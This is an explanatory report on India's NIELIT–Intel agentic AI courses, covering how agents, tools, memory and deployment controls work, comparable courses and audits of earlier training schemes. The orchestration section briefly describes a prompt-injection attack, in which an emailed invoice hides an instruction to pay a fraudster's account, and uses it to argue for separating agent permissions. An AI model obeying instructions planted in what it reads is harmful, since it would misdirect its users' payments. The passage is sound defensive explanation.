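# The Agentic AI Skilling Program of the Indian Government and Intel

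## What was launched, and by whom

The National Institute of Electronics and Information Technology (NIELIT) launched the Agentic AI Skilling Program, a pair of courses on AI agents, with Intel India in New Delhi in early September 2026. NIELIT is a training body under the Indian government's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), and Intel India is the Indian arm of the American chipmaker. "Skilling" is the usual Indian word for job training, including retraining for people already in work. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps, using software tools and acting on what they return. "Agentic AI" refers to such agents and the systems built from them.

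"Agentic AI for Everyone" is an introduction in which learners set up agents on no-code platforms, where they build automated workflows by arranging blocks on a screen. "Engineering Agentic AI Systems" covers the design and deployment of agents in more depth, partly using code.

The organisers present the courses as preparation for work, and the main question is whether courses like these can provide it. The program has no published results yet, and no enrolment, completion or job figures have surfaced, which is unsurprising because it launched only in September 2026. News coverage that names the two courses seems to stop on 5 September. For now, the evidence has to come from records of earlier Indian programmes, controlled trials of training, tests of agents and hiring data, all of which is indirect because none of it covers people who took either course.

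### The launch event

NIELIT and Intel India announced the courses at a "National Leadership Dialogue" on the theme "Preparing the Future Workforce for the Agentic AI Era". The event took place at the India Habitat Centre in New Delhi, and the guests included senior government representatives, according to Odisha Diary's *NIELIT and Intel India Organized National Leadership Dialogue* (2026).

The event probably took place on 2 September or shortly before, although press reports of it date from 3 September. India Education Diary's *NIELIT and Intel India Organized National Leadership Dialogue* (2026) appeared at 12:01 that day and describes the event in the past tense. The file name of its photograph carries a time stamp of 11:13 the same morning, and a gathering of officials is unlikely to have finished and had photographs ready for the press by then.

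Vajiram and Ravi's *Agentic AI Skilling Program* (2026) condenses a release that the government's Press Information Bureau had issued two days earlier. Vajiram and Ravi coaches civil-service candidates, and companies like it turn such releases into study notes because Indian civil-service exams include questions on current government schemes. The summary gives the program's aim as widening access to "industry-aligned" learning about agentic AI and helping to develop AI talent in the country. This aim is more modest than the theme of the event, because NIELIT could meet it by enrolling a lot of people, but would have to find out what those people did afterwards to show that it had prepared a workforce.

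S. Krishnan, the ministry's most senior civil servant, had set out the economic case for this kind of training two months earlier, at an industry summit on 9 July. The Pioneer's *Skilling vital in India's goal of becoming AI solutions capital* (2026) reported his argument that heavy investment was going into AI infrastructure and foundation models while companies everywhere were slow to adopt AI. He saw an opportunity for India to become the place where the work of deploying AI gets done, much of it in global capability centres, the offices in India through which multinational companies run their own technology, research and business services. He expected automation to take over routine tasks and people to move to higher-value ones, and said deploying AI would still require a human interface. Krishnan also called for colleges and companies to redesign their training, and said the government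 was working with industry bodies on targeted skilling.

If Krishnan is right that the skill in short supply is fitting AI into an existing business, a course on building agent workflows is a sensible response. But this is a forecast from an official whose job includes promoting the sector. It depends on whether employers want to hire newly trained people for deployment work, and whether agents will soon do most of that work themselves. Hiring data can help answer the first question, and tests of agents can help answer the second.

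### What "beyond generative AI" means

The program's purpose is to "move beyond generative AI" and teach people to use AI agents and multi-agent systems, according to Business Today's *Indian govt launches Agentic AI Skilling Program with Intel to prepare workforce* (2026).

Generative AI produces text, images or code in answer to a request. A shopkeeper whose rice supplier has emailed to announce a price rise can paste in the email and ask for a polite reply, but must still check the stock, compare suppliers and send the message. An AI agent starts from a goal, such as keeping two weeks of rice in stock at the best price. It opens the email, checks the stock sheet, finds nine days' supply left and asks two other suppliers for quotes. When they reply, it places an order or drafts one for the shopkeeper to approve. In a multi-agent system, several agents divide the task and pass work to one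 another. One might read the mail, another track the stock, and a third check each order against the month's budget. Somebody has to write the rules or choose the software that decides which agent or tool acts next and with what information, which engineers call orchestration.

Vajiram and Ravi divide an agent's work into perception, reasoning, planning, action and reflection. In the shop, the agent perceives by reading the email and the stock sheet, reasons that nine days is too little, plans to seek quotes before ordering, and acts by sending the requests. It then reflects by checking whether the replies solved the problem, and changes its plan if they did not.

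The company writes that agentic AI can set goals, but in ordinary use a person sets the overall goal and the agent works out the intermediate steps. The company's claim that the AI "learns from the results" is fair within a single task, where the agent can detect that a supplier has not answered and try another. But the underlying model usually stays the same afterwards, so the agent will have a record of the unreliable supplier next month only if someone has given the system a place to store such notes.

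"Beyond" can also mislead, because the model that reads the supplier's email and picks the next step is usually the same kind of large language model that would have written the polite reply. To make it an agent, people add tools, permission to use them, and a loop that feeds each result back to the model. Someone who wants to work with agents has to learn where to put limits and approvals as well as how to phrase a request, because a poor order loses the shopkeeper money rather than just the minute wasted on a poor draft. The government had already made this connection in February 2026, at a roundtable on agentic AI during the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Digital India, the ministry's programme for digital services, described a shift from systems that support human decisions to agents that carry out complex tasks across a company, and said this shift affects safety, accountability,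 cybersecurity and public trust, among other things.

### NIELIT and its digital university

NIELIT teaches and certifies people in computing and electronics. Many Indians know it for its Course on Computer Concepts, a basic computer-literacy certificate that some state governments require of applicants for clerical jobs. That requirement gives the certificate part of its value. No one has announced a similar requirement for the new course on agents, so its value will depend more on how private employers regard it.

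Most of India's large job-training schemes belong to a different ministry, the Ministry of Skill Development and Entrepreneurship. One of its main bodies, the National Skill Development Corporation (NSDC), is a public-private company that funds and arranges training in many trades through partners. NIELIT answers to the technology ministry, MeitY, and runs its own courses in one technical field. Intel has worked with both ministries. Storyboard18's *India partners with Intel to train 1 lakh youth in AI* covers Intel's February 2025 course with the skills ministry and NSDC, which is hosted on that ministry's platform, the Skill India Digital Hub. Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission, Intel India tie up to advance AI capabilities and skilling* (2025) reports that Intel India signed a skilling agreement with the IndiaAI Mission, MeitY's national AI programme. NIELIT was also a partner in Intel's AI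 Impact Festival, according to NeGD's *Shri Jitin Prasada Addresses AI Impact Festival*.

The ministries' responsibilities overlap. DQIndia's *India's AI Workforce* reported that when the skills minister, Jayant Chaudhary, reviewed national AI training, he included the FutureSkills part of the IndiaAI Mission, which belongs to MeitY. The government describes education, skilling, employment and entrepreneurship as a single "whole-of-life approach" in PIB's *Empowering India's Skill Ecosystem* (2026). Still, the distinction matters for judging the new courses, because most of what auditors and researchers know about Indian job training concerns the skills ministry's schemes, and NIELIT could do better or worse than those.

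NIELIT Digital University is the institute's online platform. On 10 September, a week after the Intel launch, NIELIT began adding courses from Saylor University, an American online institution, according to IANS's *NIELIT–Saylor University partnership widens access to digital university courses, contemporary tech skills* (2026). The Saylor courses are free and self-paced, and cover AI, programming, data science, cybersecurity and business management. David Shulman, Saylor's provost, said they could reach students and working professionals in smaller cities and underserved regions.

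On the same occasion, NIELIT exchanged agreements with eight organisations, including the Confederation of Indian Industry, the software-industry association NASSCOM and the Electronics Sector Skills Council of India. The agreements cover certification, teacher training, internships and online learning, largely through the same platform. Internships would probably matter most for employment, since they bring learners into contact with employers, but IANS did not report how many places there would be. Krishnan, who inaugurated the Saylor partnership, again spoke of matching training to industry's needs.

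It is unclear whether NIELIT Digital University hosts the Intel courses, though it would be a suitable platform. Vajiram and Ravi do not name a platform, and the IANS report does not mention Intel.

### The terms of the program

Vajiram and Ravi's summary lists the names of the courses, the organisers, the aim, the subjects and the kinds of software involved. It has no information on fees, number of hours, entry requirements, teaching language, assessment, certificates, enrolment targets, budget or which organiser does what.

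The missing course hours are the most serious gap, because courses with nearly identical titles differ greatly in length. NIELIT's prospectus *Agentic AI* describes another course on its Virtual Academy, which is self-paced, lasts two hours, and aims to teach learners to develop agents that perform complex tasks with minimal human intervention. A separate course at IIT Kanpur, one of India's leading engineering institutes, has the same name as the first Intel course. EICTA, IIT Kanpur's *Agentic AI for Everyone* runs online for 20 hours and costs ₹6,000 plus tax, and its third batch starts on 10 October 2026. Students automate work across email, documents and spreadsheets, and finish by deploying a live project.

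In two hours, a learner can watch an agent work and perhaps assemble a simple one, but would hardly have time to find out why an agent failed on the third step of a task and fix it. A longer course could list the same topics as a two-hour one, so the topics of the Intel courses are little guide to how well anyone will know them by the end.

It is also partly unclear who can take part. The word "Everyone" and the no-code platforms suggest that the first course requires no programming, while the second probably requires some because it uses code-based frameworks. Teaching only in English or requiring a computer would exclude many of the people who could benefit most from an introductory course. A great many Indians go online only by phone, and NIELIT's two-hour course requires a recent computer or laptop, preferably with at least 4 GB of memory.

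Learners on Intel's 2025 course receive a certificate from the skills ministry, NSDC, Skill India and Intel, according to Storyboard18. An employer can see from the certificate who backed the course, but not whether the holder can build an agent that works. Showing that would take a supervised practical test or a project that the employer could inspect. The 2025 course had a public target of one lakh (100,000) young people, against which anyone can compare later enrolment. A target for the new courses would allow the same check, though it would count learners rather than jobs.

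The division of work between the partners matters because Intel sells hardware for running AI agents. Its separate course on agentic AI presents its Xeon server processors as the computing foundation for deploying them. This is not improper, and a chipmaker's engineers may well know more about deployment than a public institute's teachers. But graduates will look for work at companies that run agents on many suppliers' hardware and cloud services. If Intel wrote the syllabus, NIELIT's main contribution to quality would be to make sure that the skills apply to other suppliers' products and that the final assessment measures those skills.

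## What the two courses teach

The public description of the two courses is four sentences in Vajiram and Ravi's summary of the government release. "Agentic AI for Everyone" introduces workflow automation, AI agents and multi-agent systems, and emphasises productivity, business change and decision support. Learners practise designing and governing AI-powered workflows and agents on no-code platforms. The announced topics of "Engineering Agentic AI Systems" are agent architecture, tool integration, orchestration, memory and deployment. Its learners use code-based frameworks, no-code platforms and low-code platforms (where they add short pieces of code to ready-made blocks) to build "scalable and production-ready" systems.

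The five topics are sensible, since almost anyone who builds an agent for a company has to deal with all of them. The general methods for building agents are well known, but NIELIT and Intel have not published a syllabus showing how these courses teach them.

This office task illustrates the topics but does not come from either course. A company orders 40 chairs at ₹4,500 each, or ₹180,000 before tax. The supplier emails an invoice for 40 chairs at ₹4,800 each, or ₹192,000. Somebody has to read the invoice, check it against the order and draft a payment for a manager to approve.

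### Fixed workflows and agents

In ordinary workflow automation, a person decides every step in advance. On a no-code platform, the builder does this by placing blocks on the screen and connecting them with lines. For example, the first block might start the workflow whenever an email arrives with an invoice attached. In the second, a language model reads the invoice and fills in the supplier's name, the order number and the total. Another block looks up the order in the company's records, and the next compares the two totals. The workflow drafts a payment if the totals match and forwards the invoice to the accounts clerk if they don't.

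This workflow uses AI but is not an agent, because the model only fills in a form and the builder has already drawn every route the invoice can take. In an agent, the model picks each step after seeing the result of the last one. After finding that the prices differ, the agent might search the mailbox and find a three-week-old message from the supplier announcing a new price of ₹4,800. It might then look for a reply from the purchasing manager accepting the price. If it finds one, it might draft the payment with both messages attached. If it doesn't, it might draft a query to the supplier.

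Nobody had to plan those routes in advance, which is useful when exceptions are too varied to list. The risk is that the agent could take the supplier's announcement as proof that the company had agreed to the new price.

A fixed workflow is probably the better starting point for this task. The rules are easy to write, and the same invoice follows the same route each time, which makes mistakes easier to find. The company could then give an agent only the invoices that fail to match. A beginner who learns to divide a task this way will avoid much needless expense. The introductory course is well suited to teach this, since its announced contents include both workflows and agents.

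Other teachers treat the choice of whether to use an agent as a basic topic. Singhal (2026) included it in the opening session of *Agentic AI Workshop 2026* at New York University's Center for Data Science. Intel also lists "workflow versus agent architectures" among the skills for *Agents & Agentic AI Fundamentals*, a separate course of at least two hours for staff of companies in its partner programme.

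Building an agent without code looks much like building the fixed workflow. The learner adds an agent block, chooses a model, writes instructions in ordinary language, and attaches tools such as email or a spreadsheet by logging in to each account. Because the platform handles the rest without showing the steps, the learner can have a working agent within an hour or so but may have little idea why it searched the mailbox twice or stopped halfway. When a platform has no setting for something, the learner usually has to add code or do without.

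Intel has taught no-code AI tools to Indian officials before, through *AI for Current Workforce*, a program that requires no coding experience. The participants were staff at two government agencies, National Informatics Centre Services Inc. and Invest India. Intel's account consists of a short success story and a testimonial from one agency's managing director. Neither mentions anything the staff later built, so the episode is evidence of little more than Intel's ability to run such a course.

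### The loop and its tools

Inside an agent, a model takes turns with ordinary software that engineers call a harness. The harness first sends the model the instructions, the goal, a list of tools and the supplier's email. The model replies with text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, in this case the attachment reader and the name of the invoice file. The harness runs the tool, adds the text of the invoice to the record of the task, and sends the whole record back to the model.

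The model now outputs a request to search for order 1178, and the search returns 40 chairs at ₹4,500. The model compares this with the invoice and outputs a request to search the mailbox. The loop continues until the model produces a final answer instead of another request. The harness stops the loop if it reaches a limit, such as 20 rounds.

The model can only request an action in text, and the harness opens the file or accesses the accounts only if the rules allow it. A builder can therefore program the harness to refuse any payment above ₹50,000 without a manager's approval, whatever the model writes. This is much safer than instructing the model to be careful with large sums.

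"Agent architecture", one of the announced topics of the engineering course, refers to how a builder arranges these parts. Some agents choose one step at a time, while others write a plan first, which a person can inspect before the agent acts. The plan for the chairs would need changing, though, as soon as the prices turned out to differ. The builder also has to decide where to put checks and whether one agent should do everything.

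Tool integration means connecting the agent to the company's email, records and accounts. The model has no access to a tool's inner workings, so it relies on a written description, which mainly consists of the tool's name, an explanation of what it does and a list of the inputs it needs. For the order search, the explanation might be "Returns the items, quantities and unit prices on a purchase order", with the order number as the only input. If the explanation left out unit prices, the model might compare only the totals. If the company also had a search tool for sales orders and both descriptions just mentioned "orders", the model could easily pick the wrong tool.

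Tool results need to be written as carefully as tool descriptions. Suppose the model misreads the order number as 1187, which doesn't exist. A result such as "No order 1187. This supplier has one open order, 1178" lets it correct the mistake in the next round, whereas a blank page may lead it to conclude that the company never ordered the chairs.

Developers once had to write a separate connection between each AI application and each tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for describing and calling tools, lets many applications use the same connection. Singhal's workshop and a 12-week course on agents at the International Institute of Information Technology (IIIT) Hyderabad both cover it. NIELIT and Intel have not announced which standards or frameworks their engineering course uses. The choice matters to learners because skills in a common standard transfer more easily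 to another employer than skills in one company's software.

### Memory

Most models keep nothing from one round of the loop to the next. They appear to remember the invoice because the harness sends the entire record each time. Engineers call this record short-term memory, and it has a maximum size. On a long task, the harness has to shorten or drop older parts, and a detail such as "the manager accepted the price for this order only" can disappear.

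Long-term memory is a store outside the model, usually a database, that the agent can write to and search. After the chair invoice, the agent might save a note that this supplier raised its price to ₹4,800 and that the purchasing manager agreed. When the next invoice arrives, the harness can find the note and add it to the record, so the agent doesn't have to search the mailbox again.

Software can find such a note by an exact label, like the supplier's account number, or by similarity of meaning. For a search by meaning, a model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts on related subjects get similar embeddings, so the software turns the agent's question into an embedding too and retrieves the notes closest to it. Adding the retrieved text to what the model reads is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). NIELIT's *Online Internship in Agentic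 AI*, an eight-week course that began in July 2026, has 11 modules, including one on embeddings and one on RAG.

Similarity search is helpful for finding a passage in a company's purchasing policy, where the question and the policy may use different words. The agent should look up a bank account by its number instead, because similarity search could confuse two suppliers with nearly the same name.

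A wrong note can do more lasting damage than a wrong step. If the agent saves "₹4,800 agreed" when the manager refused, it may approve the higher price on every later invoice. The builder therefore has to decide who can add notes, whether they expire, and how a clerk can correct them. The announcement's only reference to this topic is the word "memory", so it is unclear how much of it the engineering course covers.

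### Orchestration and multi-agent systems

A company could split the invoice task among three agents. One reads the invoice, another checks it against the order and the mailbox, and a third drafts the payment. A coordinator passes the work between them. It can be a simple program that always follows the same sequence or another model that selects the next agent.

Each hand-off has to include the task, the information needed for it, the limits on what the agent may do, and the required format of the answer. If the reading agent passes on only "Invoice for 40 chairs, order 1178, total ₹192,000", the checking agent can detect that the total is ₹12,000 too high, but it has to find out whether the supplier raised the price or added a delivery charge. If the reading agent also sends the unit price and a copy of the invoice, the checking agent can immediately identify that each chair costs ₹300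 more.

Dividing the work among agents can improve security. Anyone can email the company, so a fraudster could send an invoice with a hidden instruction to pay a different bank account. If the agent that reads invoices has no access to the payment system, the instruction has to get past another agent to do harm. The company should also take the account number from its own supplier records, never from the invoice. Dividing the work also helps with volume, since several agents can work at the same time when 300 invoices need checking at the end of the month.

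With several agents, every hand-off can lose information, and every extra agent means more calls to a model. One agent would probably be enough for the chairs. Singhal gave a full session to these trade-offs, covering when to divide the work, what each agent needs to know, and how to organise hand-offs and review. The announced contents of "Agentic AI for Everyone" also include multi-agent systems, which is ambitious for beginners. A course could easily have learners connect five agents because the result looks impressive, when one agent with clear instructions would have done the job better.

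### Deployment and governance

An agent that handles the chair example correctly in a classroom still needs more work before a company can leave it running. Deployment means putting the agent on a server or platform where it handles real invoices, and adding the controls needed to make this acceptable.

The first step is to limit the agent's permissions by giving it its own account in the payment system, with the right to draft a payment but not to release it. The agent also needs a log of every tool it used, with the inputs, the results and the version of its instructions at the time. If an auditor asks in March why the company paid ₹4,800 for a ₹4,500 chair, the finance team can find the email the agent relied on. Without a log, the team could only ask the model to explain the payment, and the explanation might be a plausible guess.

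Agents also need cost limits, because the harness sends the growing record to the model in every round. If the instructions and the email come to 2,000 words and each round adds 1,000, the model receives 20,000 words in total over five rounds, but 65,000 over ten. Model providers often charge less for text they have just processed, which reduces the increase, but an agent that gets stuck and keeps searching the same mailbox can still run up a large bill overnight. A maximum number of rounds per invoice and a daily budget would prevent this.

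How well human approval catches errors depends on what the approver can see. A manager who sees only the message "Pay ₹192,000 to the chair supplier?" will probably approve it. If the message also shows the ordered price, the invoiced price and the email that is supposed to justify the difference, the manager has a fair chance of noticing that nobody at the company accepted the increase.

A list of project stages from NIIT, a private training company easily confused with NIELIT, suggests how much work this involves. Students prepare sample cases with known answers, connect tools and audit trails, add a way for the agent to pass difficult cases to a person, and "Observe, Secure, and Set Budgets". They also use "shadow traffic", which means running a system on real cases without putting its output into effect. For the chairs, the agent would draft payments for a month while the accounts clerk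 carried on as before, and the company would compare the results. The announced topic of deployment could cover all of this or only a single lesson on uploading an agent to a cloud service.

Learners in the introductory course are supposed to practise "governing" workflows and agents, although none of the announced topics is named deployment. In a company, governing would normally include deciding who may build an agent, what data it can read, which actions need approval and who is responsible for mistakes such as paying the wrong supplier. These decisions require no programming, and a finance manager may be better at them than an engineer. It is encouraging that the organisers included governance in a beginners' course.

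### The arithmetic of ten steps

Controls and checks matter so much because small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose the agent needs ten steps to handle an invoice, each step is right 95% of the time, and a mistake in one step has no bearing on mistakes in the others. If every step has to be right, the chance of success is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

So an agent that looks reliable at every step would get only about 60% of invoices entirely right, leaving at least one mistake in about 400 of every 1,000. The 95% is an assumption for this example, not a measurement of any agent.

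Now suppose that the builder adds a check after each step, and that the checks catch and correct four errors in five. The chance that a step remains wrong falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of success rises to

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

About 96 of the 1,000 invoices would still contain a mistake. If a manager then catches four in five of those before approving payment, about 19 remain, and the company gets 98% right. Shortening a task can also help as much as improving each step. An agent that needed only two steps would get about 90% right without any checks.

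Checks can also waste staff time on false alarms. The 1,000 invoices involve 10,000 steps, of which about 500 are wrong. The checks catch four in five of these, which makes 400 justified alarms. If they also flag 2% of the 9,500 correct steps, they add 190 false alarms, nearly a third of the total. Staff who see too many false alarms will start to ignore the justified ones.

The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that mistakes are independent. Some suppliers send clean digital invoices, while others send blurred photographs of a printout, on which the agent may get the name, quantity and total all wrong. When mistakes cluster like this, more invoices have no mistakes than if they were independent. If each step is right 95% of the time, the true success rate could be as low as 50%, if no invoice has more than one mistake, or as high as 95%, if all the mistakes fall on the same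 invoices. Clustering also helps the company, which can send the blurred photographs to a clerk and let the agent do the rest.

The agent and its checks can also make the same mistakes, which is more worrying. If the same model reads the blurred photograph twice, it may well misread it the same way both times. If such checks caught only one error in five, instead of four in five, the success rate would be about 66%, barely better than with no checks. A good check uses different evidence. For example, multiplying 40 by ₹4,800 and comparing the answer with the invoice total takes one line of code and will catch most misread digits. The manager may also miss the mistakes that get past the checks, since these tend to look right.

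The calculation is too pessimistic in treating every mistake as final. An agent that looks up the wrong order and finds 12 desks instead of 40 chairs can go back and reread the order number. How often real agents do this has to be tested. In a course, the calculation is most useful as a reason to have learners run their agent on a hundred invoices and count the failures, because even an agent that fails four times in ten will probably succeed in a single demonstration.

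### How other Indian courses compare

Several Indian institutions, including IIT Kanpur, IIIT Hyderabad and NIELIT itself, publish details about their other courses that are not available for the NIELIT–Intel courses. The Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru runs *Agentic AI Coding*, with 90-minute classes on Saturdays and Sundays over six weekends. The fees in the table include 18% tax where it applies.

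| Course | Length | Fee | Programming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Agentic AI for Everyone", NIELIT and Intel | Not announced | Not announced | No-code platforms |
| "Engineering Agentic AI Systems", NIELIT and Intel | Not announced | Not announced | No-code, low-code and code |
| "Agentic AI", NIELIT | 2 hours, self-paced | Free | None required |
| Online internship, NIELIT | 8 weeks, self-paced | ₹1,000 | Code-based frameworks |
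| "Agentic AI for Everyone", EICTA, IIT Kanpur | 20 hours | ₹7,080 | Guided scripting |
| "Agentic AI Coding", IISc | 6 weekends, 18 hours of classes | ₹29,500 | Agents help write the code |
| "Agentic AI: From Concepts to Practice", IIIT Hyderabad | 12 weeks, about 144 hours | ₹106,200 | Basic coding required |

Some other courses are longer. IIT Delhi's *Advanced Certificate in Agentic AI* lasts six months, with three hours of class on Saturdays, and Millennium Post's *Course on building agentic AI systems to upskill engineers* describes a 25-week programme of live classes.

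Price per hour is a poor measure of value here because the courses count hours differently. IISc charges about ₹1,640 per hour for 18 hours of class time alone, while IIIT Hyderabad charges about ₹740 per hour for 12 hours a week that include assignments and projects. NIELIT's own prices are so low that the Intel courses could be free or nearly free. That would be an advantage over the Hyderabad course, which many unemployed graduates can't afford. The Hyderabad course mostly improves the skills of people who already have jobs. IIIT Hyderabad prefers applicants with at least a year of work experience, and only 15% of its past learners were under 25.

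According to its description, NIELIT's two-hour course teaches learners to develop agents, but seven of its 12 topics are about chatbots, including their types, applications and advantages. Each topic gets ten minutes on average. The course is free, and a beginner could still find it a pleasant introduction.

NIELIT's internship is far more substantial than the other course. It is open to undergraduates and teaches LangChain and LangGraph, two widely used frameworks for building agents. Students also cover document search tools, short-term and long-term memory, orchestration and human approval, and must finish a project to receive a certificate. Although it is called an internship, students work at their own pace on an e-learning portal, and the prospectus does not mention placing them with an employer.

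The internship also uses the term "production-ready" loosely. The term appears in its objectives and in the announcement of the Intel engineering course. The module on "Production Agents" lists six topics on memory and one on streaming, which means showing an answer while the model is still generating it. The syllabus has no topic on permissions, logs, budgets or testing. If the engineering course reuses this material, its graduates will know how to build the invoice agent but may not know how to test whether it works.

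IIT Kanpur's course is the closest to the introductory course in name and audience, but it relies on Google's Gemini model and office software, and its instructor is a Google engineer. This makes it more convenient for offices that already use Google's products. The NIELIT–Intel course could suit a wider or narrower range of offices, depending on which no-code platforms it uses.

The IISc course instead teaches students to use agents to write, test and deploy software, starting from a written specification. A student in the engineering course could also ask a coding agent to write most of the invoice system. That would make it less important to know a particular framework's commands and more important to be able to specify what the system should do and check that it does it.

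The Hyderabad course began under almost the same name as the NIELIT–Intel one. SME Channels' *IIIT Hyderabad Launches 3-Month Certificate Program on Engineering Agentic AI Systems* (2026) announced it in February, although the institute now advertises it as "Agentic AI: From Concepts to Practice". An employer who sees "Engineering Agentic AI Systems" on an application will therefore have to ask where the applicant took the course. Karthik Vaidhyanathan, who teaches the Hyderabad course, told SME Channels that engineering matters at least as much as the models. The syllabus is consistent with this view, as one of its four modules covers testing, deployment and monitoring.

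Testing is the biggest omission from what NIELIT and Intel have announced. Singhal's workshop and the Hyderabad course both include evaluation, and NIIT's students prepare test cases before they build. Even Intel's two-hour course for its partners covers how to evaluate an agent, including when to use a person as the judge and when to use another model. The engineering course may well include testing as part of its deployment topic, and Intel could easily supply the material. Until the organisers publish a syllabus, an employer could learn more by asking a graduate how many invoices out of a hundred their agent handled correctly, and how they know, than by reading the names of the five topics.

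## What records and audits show about earlier programmes

Intel has worked with the Indian government on training since at least 2014. Most of the figures from that work count people at an early stage of a course, and far fewer may finish. In the current phase of PMKVY, the skills ministry's main job-training scheme, 3.15 million people had enrolled by 16 February 2025, according to Parliament's Standing Committee on Labour, Textiles and Skill Development. Of these, 2.45 million had been trained, 1.61 million assessed and 1.49 million certified. The biggest drop came between training and assessment, mainly because many trainees had missed too many classes to qualify.

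A minister could truthfully announce any of these four numbers, and the largest is more than twice the smallest. None of them counts jobs.

### Intel's record since 2014

In October 2014, NIELIT and Intel India agreed to run digital-literacy courses and online examinations together. Intel was to write the assessment software and vet NIELIT's courses on electronics design and manufacturing, according to Electronics Maker's *Government of India and Intel join hands for conducting ESDM courses* (2014). The partnership supported a national campaign to make one member of every household digitally literate, but the report gives no separate target for the partnership.

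Debjani Ghosh, who then ran Intel's South Asian business, said at the signing that the company's digital-literacy work had "reached out to" over 3 million citizens. Business Insider India quoted her as saying that Intel had helped to skill more than 3.5 million people and was aiming for 5 million. The two totals may well count different things, since a one-hour demonstration is enough to reach someone but teaching them a skill takes longer. Both describe work that Intel had done before the agreement.

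NIELIT reported that day that it had skilled more than 900,000 people in 2013–14, up from about 400,000 the year before. An institute can grow that fast by offering short literacy courses, but is unlikely to do so with courses that prepare people for technical jobs.

Five years later, Intel held a workshop called "Artificial Intelligence 4 Leaders" for officials from central ministries. It did so with the National e-Governance Division (NeGD), a MeitY body that supports digital government. NeGD's notice describes a one-day workshop but dates it 11–12 September 2019. The notice names two of the speakers and includes no target or attendance figure.

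The 2023 project was closer to the new courses. NIELIT and Intel India trained teachers for a course called "AI Development Associate", which fitted the national framework for grading vocational qualifications. Training teachers is a sensible use of a chipmaker's engineers, since each teacher can teach many classes. But the public record is a single line in a list of NIELIT news items, announcing that the training had begun. The Intel partnership would be easier to judge if the record also showed how many teachers finished, how many students they taught and whether an employer ever asked for the certificate.

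In mid-February 2025, Storyboard18 reported that Intel and the skills ministry had launched a course called "AI for Entrepreneurship". It was supposed to reach 100,000 learners by the end of the year, a target the organisers could meet even if no learner started a business. The course covers what AI can do for a business, business strategy and creative problem-solving. The organisers called it a "micro-learning" module, which suggests that a learner could finish it quickly.

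Intel signed its agreement with the IndiaAI Mission in May 2025. Daily Excelsior's *Intel India, IndiaAI Mission collaborate to bolster AI capabilities and skilling* lists four programmes: one each for school students, start-ups and public-sector leaders, and one to bring Bhashini, the government's language-translation platform, to remote classrooms. The report gives no numerical target for any of them. Abhishek Singh, the mission's chief executive, said the work with Intel had already helped train "thousands of students" in the basics of AI. Job figures would be the wrong test for these students because they are still at school, but a count of those who finished a project would have been more informative than "thousands".

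Intel can reach large numbers of Indians with its courses, and government bodies keep choosing to work with it. The number of people who found work through these projects is unknown because the published figures cover only people reached, skilled or trained.

### What Intel and other companies gain

Intel has a commercial interest in PCs as well as servers. Gokul Subramaniam, who spoke for the company at the February 2025 launch, is president of Intel India and a vice president of Intel's Client Computing Group, which is responsible for PC chips. Intel promotes "AI PCs", which can run smaller AI models on the machine itself. In its Xeon course description, Intel calls the server chip's AI features "essential" for deploying agents at scale. This is a sales claim, since many companies pay a model provider and never choose a chip.

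More agents probably mean more business for Intel. In the invoice example, the harness, the mailbox search and the company's records all run on ordinary processors, whichever chip runs the model. Intel therefore gains from almost any course that gets companies to use agents, without having to make the course an advertisement.

The conflict of interest is more likely to affect what the course advises. A company that sells computing power has little reason to tell learners when a fixed workflow or a single agent would be enough, and it has a reason to favour running models on one's own hardware over renting them. It is unclear whether the new NIELIT courses use Intel products. If the exercises run in a web browser, the make of the learner's processor will hardly matter. If they need an AI PC, they would shut out most beginners.

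In return, the government gets contributions in kind that a public training institute would struggle to produce alone. The agreements mention assessment software, course vetting, mentoring for start-ups and access to Intel's technical experts. The reports of the signings do not include a monetary value for these contributions.

Other technology companies have similar arrangements. In August 2026, NSDC joined with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and Cultus Education to train 160,000 young people in cloud computing and AI, according to *Scaling India's AI Talent Pool* in Organiser, a weekly with links to the Hindu-nationalist organisation RSS. AWS probably has a more direct interest than Intel, because people who learn on one company's cloud service tend to recommend it to their employers. Meta's programme, YuvAi, aims to reach 100,000 students and developers aged 18 to 30 over three years, according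 to PIB's *AI in Education* (2026). It includes a course on language models that Meta designed, and promotes open-source AI, a field in which Meta has released its own models. It also plans to support ten student-led start-ups, which is a small target, but outsiders can check the start-ups by name.

Microsoft's programme with the skills ministry aimed to train more than 10,000 people through 200 industrial training institutes. PIB reported that the programme had already trained over 8,500.

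Adding up such figures is risky, partly because the programmes have similar names. YuvaAI is Intel's programme for school students, YuvAi is Meta's, and YUVA AI For All is a free course from the IndiaAI Mission that lasts about four hours and has a target of 10 million citizens.

### The audit of PMKVY

The evidence is far better for Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana (PMKVY), the "Prime Minister's skill development scheme", because the national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), has examined it. CAG's *Skill Development under Pradhan Mantri Kaushal Vikas Yojana* (2025), placed before Parliament on 18 December 2025, covers the first three phases, from July 2015 to March 2022. The government released about ₹102 billion for those phases, and the scheme issued 11 million certificates.

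The auditors analysed the scheme's database, examined files at the ministry and NSDC, and studied eight states. In seven of those states they also inspected 90 training centres and surveyed 1,045 trainees. They did most of this work in the second half of 2022 and returned in 2024 to check what the ministry had changed.

About half of the certificates went to people who had taken a course, usually 200 to 600 hours long. The other half recognised skills that people already had, after an assessment and at most 80 hours of orientation. CAG calculated the placement rate only for people who had taken courses. The database recorded jobs for 2.32 million (41%) of the 5.61 million of them who received certificates.

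The total number of certificates could grow while the amount of teaching shrank, because the scheme gave certificates both for completing courses and for existing skills. In June 2018, its steering committee cut the main target for courses from 3.95 million people to just under 3 million and raised the target for recognising existing skills from 4 million to 6.8 million. According to the minutes, the main reason was a shortage of money, since recognising a skill costs much less than teaching it. The ministry said it also wanted to reach the many workers who had skills but no certificate, and that it later raised the target for courses again.

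The rate varied widely around the overall 41%. It was 17% in the first phase, 51% in the second and 13% in the third. In the part of the scheme that the states ran, Assam recorded jobs for 49% of certificate holders, and Rajasthan for 161 of 24,321, less than 1%. The national database listed 12,616 placements for Uttar Pradesh, but the state agency had no record of them.

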